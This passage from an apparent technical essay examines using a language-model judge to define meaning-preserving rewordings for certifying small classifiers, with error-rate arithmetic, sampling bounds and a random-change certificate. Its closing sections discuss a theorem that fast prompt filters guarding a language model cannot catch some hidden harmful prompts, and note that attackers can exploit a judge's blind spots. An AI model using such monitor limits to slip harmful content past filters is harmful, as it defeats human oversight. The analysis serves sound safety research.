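People do not always provide a clear standard for the judge. In the exaggeration study, when an edit only added a short description of something already named, one of the three annotators said the claim had changed in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. Written rules help. The human validators in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) had to reject any paraphrase with a flipped negation, a changed number, a reversed comparison, or a swapped subject and object. But they also had to reject any other omission, weakening or addition that altered the claim, so they still had to judge for themselves whether a claim had changed.

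### From error rates to a perturbation set

A judge that is right most of the time can still define a poor set. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate rewordings of a text, of which 300 preserve the meaning. The judge accepts 95% of those 300 and rejects 90% of the other 700. It admits 285 good rewordings and 70 bad ones, so S(x) has 355 members. About 20% of S(x) (70/355) is wrongly admitted, and 5% of the good rewordings (15/300) are missing.

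The share missed is far lower than in any of the studies of word lists, edit limits and boxes. But the 15 missing rewordings may not be a random sample. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that its small judge tended to reject correct answers whose wording was not an obvious match. If other judges do the same, the missing rewordings are the unusual ones, which a small classifier is probably most likely to get wrong too. An attacker who tries odd phrasings will then find them sooner than one who picks rewordings at random.

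The wrongly admitted share depends on the candidates as much as on the judge. With the same two error rates, it changes as follows:

| Candidates that preserve the meaning, out of 1,000 | Good ones admitted | Bad ones admitted | Wrongly admitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 10 | 1% |
| 300 | 285 | 70 | 20% |
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 84% |

Klein's figures show the effect with real judges. Together, the two judges rejected 84% of the failed edits to restaurant reviews and accepted 50% of the successful ones. Since 83% of the edits in that sample were successful, 94% of the accepted edits were successful. If the same rates applied to the 1,000 candidates above, of which 300 are good, the judges would accept 150 good candidates and 112 bad ones, so 43% of the accepted set would be bad.

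A test set built with a language model that has been told to preserve meaning can be quite clean, because most of the candidates are good. But a certificate over every text that the judge accepts also covers texts that no rewording model would write. Hardly any of all possible texts mean the same as x. Most are so different that any judge would reject them, but there are also many near misses that a judge might wrongly accept.

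Adding a second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose both have the error rates in the example, their errors are independent, and the developer keeps only what both accept. The set then has about 271 good members and 7 bad ones. The share of the set that is bad falls from 20% to 2.5%, while the share of good candidates that are missed rises from 5% to about 10%. But language models learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes, in which case the second judge removes fewer errors. This is why Chen, Chen and colleagues let people decide which edits changed a claim.

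### Comparing two texts and solving the task

The arguments behind P2 concern a judge that is right about every pair, but for many pairs, comparing is easier than solving. For example, someone who could not answer a hard exam question in quantum chemistry can still see that correcting "electorn" to "electron" leaves its meaning unchanged.

Small models can do this kind of comparison well. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, the judge had to decide whether two short answers, such as "The early Polish state" and "Poland", agree. On average, the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters came within 1.4% of that of a model with 235 billion.

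Even typos become harder to judge when there are many of them. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) reports a check in which people compared 96 prompts with versions that contained random typing errors. At the lowest error rate, 88 prompts kept both their meaning and the information needed for the task, but at the highest rate only 68 did.

Other comparisons require knowledge of the subject. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests models that call software tools, and rewords the descriptions of the values that each tool expects. It gives an example of a word choice that can shift the meaning, in which "standard deviation" becomes "variance measure". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a tool that expects a standard deviation of 3 might receive 9. A judge has to know some statistics to object. GPT-5.4 checked 50 reworded descriptions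 of this kind and rated none of them as changing the intent.

The pairs behind P2 are at the far end. To decide whether adding "The reviewer liked the film" changes the meaning of "I asked for my money back", a judge has to classify the review.

A developer could use the judge only for easy pairs, such as corrected typos and layout changes. The judge would then make few mistakes, but the set would be barely larger than one built from edits that are safe in any context. The judge is most useful for rewordings of whole sentences, which include the hard pairs.

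### What happens to the proof

Suppose the judge were good enough. Let J(x, x′) be its verdict on the original x and a candidate x′. The certificate would have to prove that

for every x′ with J(x, x′) = "yes", f(x′) = f(x).

This statement combines two networks, so the verifier can no longer work with a box of 30 ranges or a list of synonyms. It has to cover every text that would make a model with billions of parameters answer "yes", along with the classifier's output on each one. Xie and colleagues put a second network into a specification, but a large language model is far too large for the verifiers that researchers use on small classifiers. A large judge therefore meets the requirement in P2 only by giving up the simple description that P3 requires.

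A proof would also cover strings that the judge wrongly accepts as having the same meaning as the original. If the judge accepts a jumble of words, the classifier has to give that jumble the original label too, or the proof fails.

The developer can instead freeze the judge's output and run the classifier on every accepted text, which in the example means 355 texts. This gives a complete guarantee for those texts but none for any others. For the rest, researchers sample random rewordings, run the classifier on each, and estimate how often it fails.

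The mathematics of sampling is exact, and it needs no access to the inside of either network. If n independent rewordings produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is about 3% for 100 rewordings and 0.3% for 1,000. This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to harmful output. The paper points out that the method is weak when failures are rare, because if no sampled output is harmful, the lower bound on the rate of harm is zero and the sample cannot distinguish a rare danger from no danger.

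*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) gives a lower bound on the pass rate that stays valid when an auditor checks the results after every draw and stops at any point. If the first t rewordings all pass, the pass rate is at least 0.05^(1/t) with 95% confidence, which is 97% after 100 passes. A single failure reduces the bound to zero. The theorem applies to one source of paraphrases, and another theorem extends it to sources close to the first.

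That dependence on the source is the main limit of every sampled guarantee. Robustness to a model's polite, tidy paraphrases is weak evidence of robustness to users who write in slang, and even weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker.

The source of the paraphrases can also violate a theorem's assumptions. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Its theorem assumes that rewording a paraphrase produces the same distribution of texts as rewording the original. The paper acknowledges that its own paraphrasing system may violate this assumption, because it retries and falls back on other methods when a rewording fails. It therefore also proves a version of the guarantee that weakens in proportion to the violation.

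### A certificate for random changes

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) state in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that their certificate covers random changes to a prompt, not changes chosen by an attacker. For a given prompt, it guarantees that the model answers a randomly changed version correctly with probability at least 1 − φ. They set φ to 0.1 in their experiments, so the guaranteed probability is at least 90%.

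The certificate depends on the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival. Random changes shift the margin by varying amounts. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a tenth of these shifts can be more than √10 (about 3.2) standard deviations from the average shift. So if the margin after the average shift is still more than 3.2 standard deviations above zero, the correct answer keeps its lead under at least 90% of the changes.

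Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points and random changes lower the lead by 1 point on average, leaving 4. With a standard deviation of 1, the required lead is 3.2, so the prompt passes. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the required lead rises to 4.7 and the prompt fails.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that the average shift is often large, and that a simple correction can predict it and subtract it from the model's scores. They tested this on classification tasks with two kinds of random change. Format changes altered the layout of the prompt template, and text changes added typos, invisible characters or markup. The table gives the share of examples they could certify with Chebyshev's inequality.

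| Model | Format changes, before correction | After | Text changes, before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

For the certified examples, accuracy on altered prompts was close to 100%, higher than guaranteed. However, the correction lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by an average of 1% to 16%, depending on the model and the kind of change.

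Zhou and colleagues did not use a judge of meaning, because they chose changes that they assumed were harmless. In principle, someone could replace the random typos with random rewordings that a judge has accepted. The guarantee would then cover 90% of the rewordings that the model generates and the judge accepts, a set that would include the judge's mistakes.

### Why not deploy the judge instead?

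If the large model understands meaning better than the small one, it is often better to use the large model as the classifier. A model that can determine whether two messages mean the same thing can usually also identify whether one of them is spam.

Cost and speed are the usual reasons not to use the stronger model as the filter itself. A filter may have to check every message on a busy service, or run on a phone, where a model hundreds of times larger would be too slow or too expensive. Running the large model once, on a fixed set of test messages, avoids both problems.

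The judge also does a different task from the filter. It needs a reference text with a known label to compare against, and a new message arrives without one. Stored examples rarely mean the same as a new message, so the large model has to classify the message directly. Its record as a judge of paraphrases is only indirect evidence of how well it will do this.

Deploying the large model also leaves the original problem unsolved, because the model now making the decisions is uncertified and much harder to certify than the small classifier it replaced.

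### When the certified model is the strongest available

Using a stronger model as the judge works best for small classifiers. The strongest existing model has no stronger model to judge it, so its developer has to use the model itself, a weaker model or people.

If a model judges its own rewordings, the test can miss the model's mistakes. Suppose the model misreads "The alarm is not inoperative" as meaning that the alarm is broken. It will label the sentence "broken" and also accept it as a rewording of "The alarm is broken". Both texts get the same label, so the test records a success. The test can detect inconsistent labels, but it can't detect an error that the model makes both when classifying and when judging.

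The same model is, however, a stronger judge when it has more time. A deployed chatbot has to answer within seconds, but a judge working beforehand could spend minutes on each pair, check its reasoning and look things up. The extra time may correct careless errors, but it is less likely to correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats however long it thinks.

A weaker or faster judge has a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that read prompts before they reach a language model. They prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that some information takes a fixed amount of computing time to recover, so a model with enough time can act on content that a faster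 filter cannot recover.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that current models are among them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way. The theorem is about harm, but its limit also applies to judging sameness of meaning if a prompt's hidden content counts as part of its meaning. An exact judge of meaning could then tell whether the writer wants something harmful, so a fast, exact judge would be a filter of the kind the theorem rules out. The theorem does not affect a large judge that checks rewordings for a small classifier, because the judge is slower than the classifier.

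Ball and colleagues expect a filter to use less compute than the model it guards, since otherwise a developer could train a new model and use that instead. They add that if the filter were as powerful as the model, someone would have to make sure the filter was aligned with human intentions. Using a frontier model as the judge of meaning raises the same difficulty, because people would have to check its verdicts, and they agree least about the small changes of wording where the judge most needs checking.
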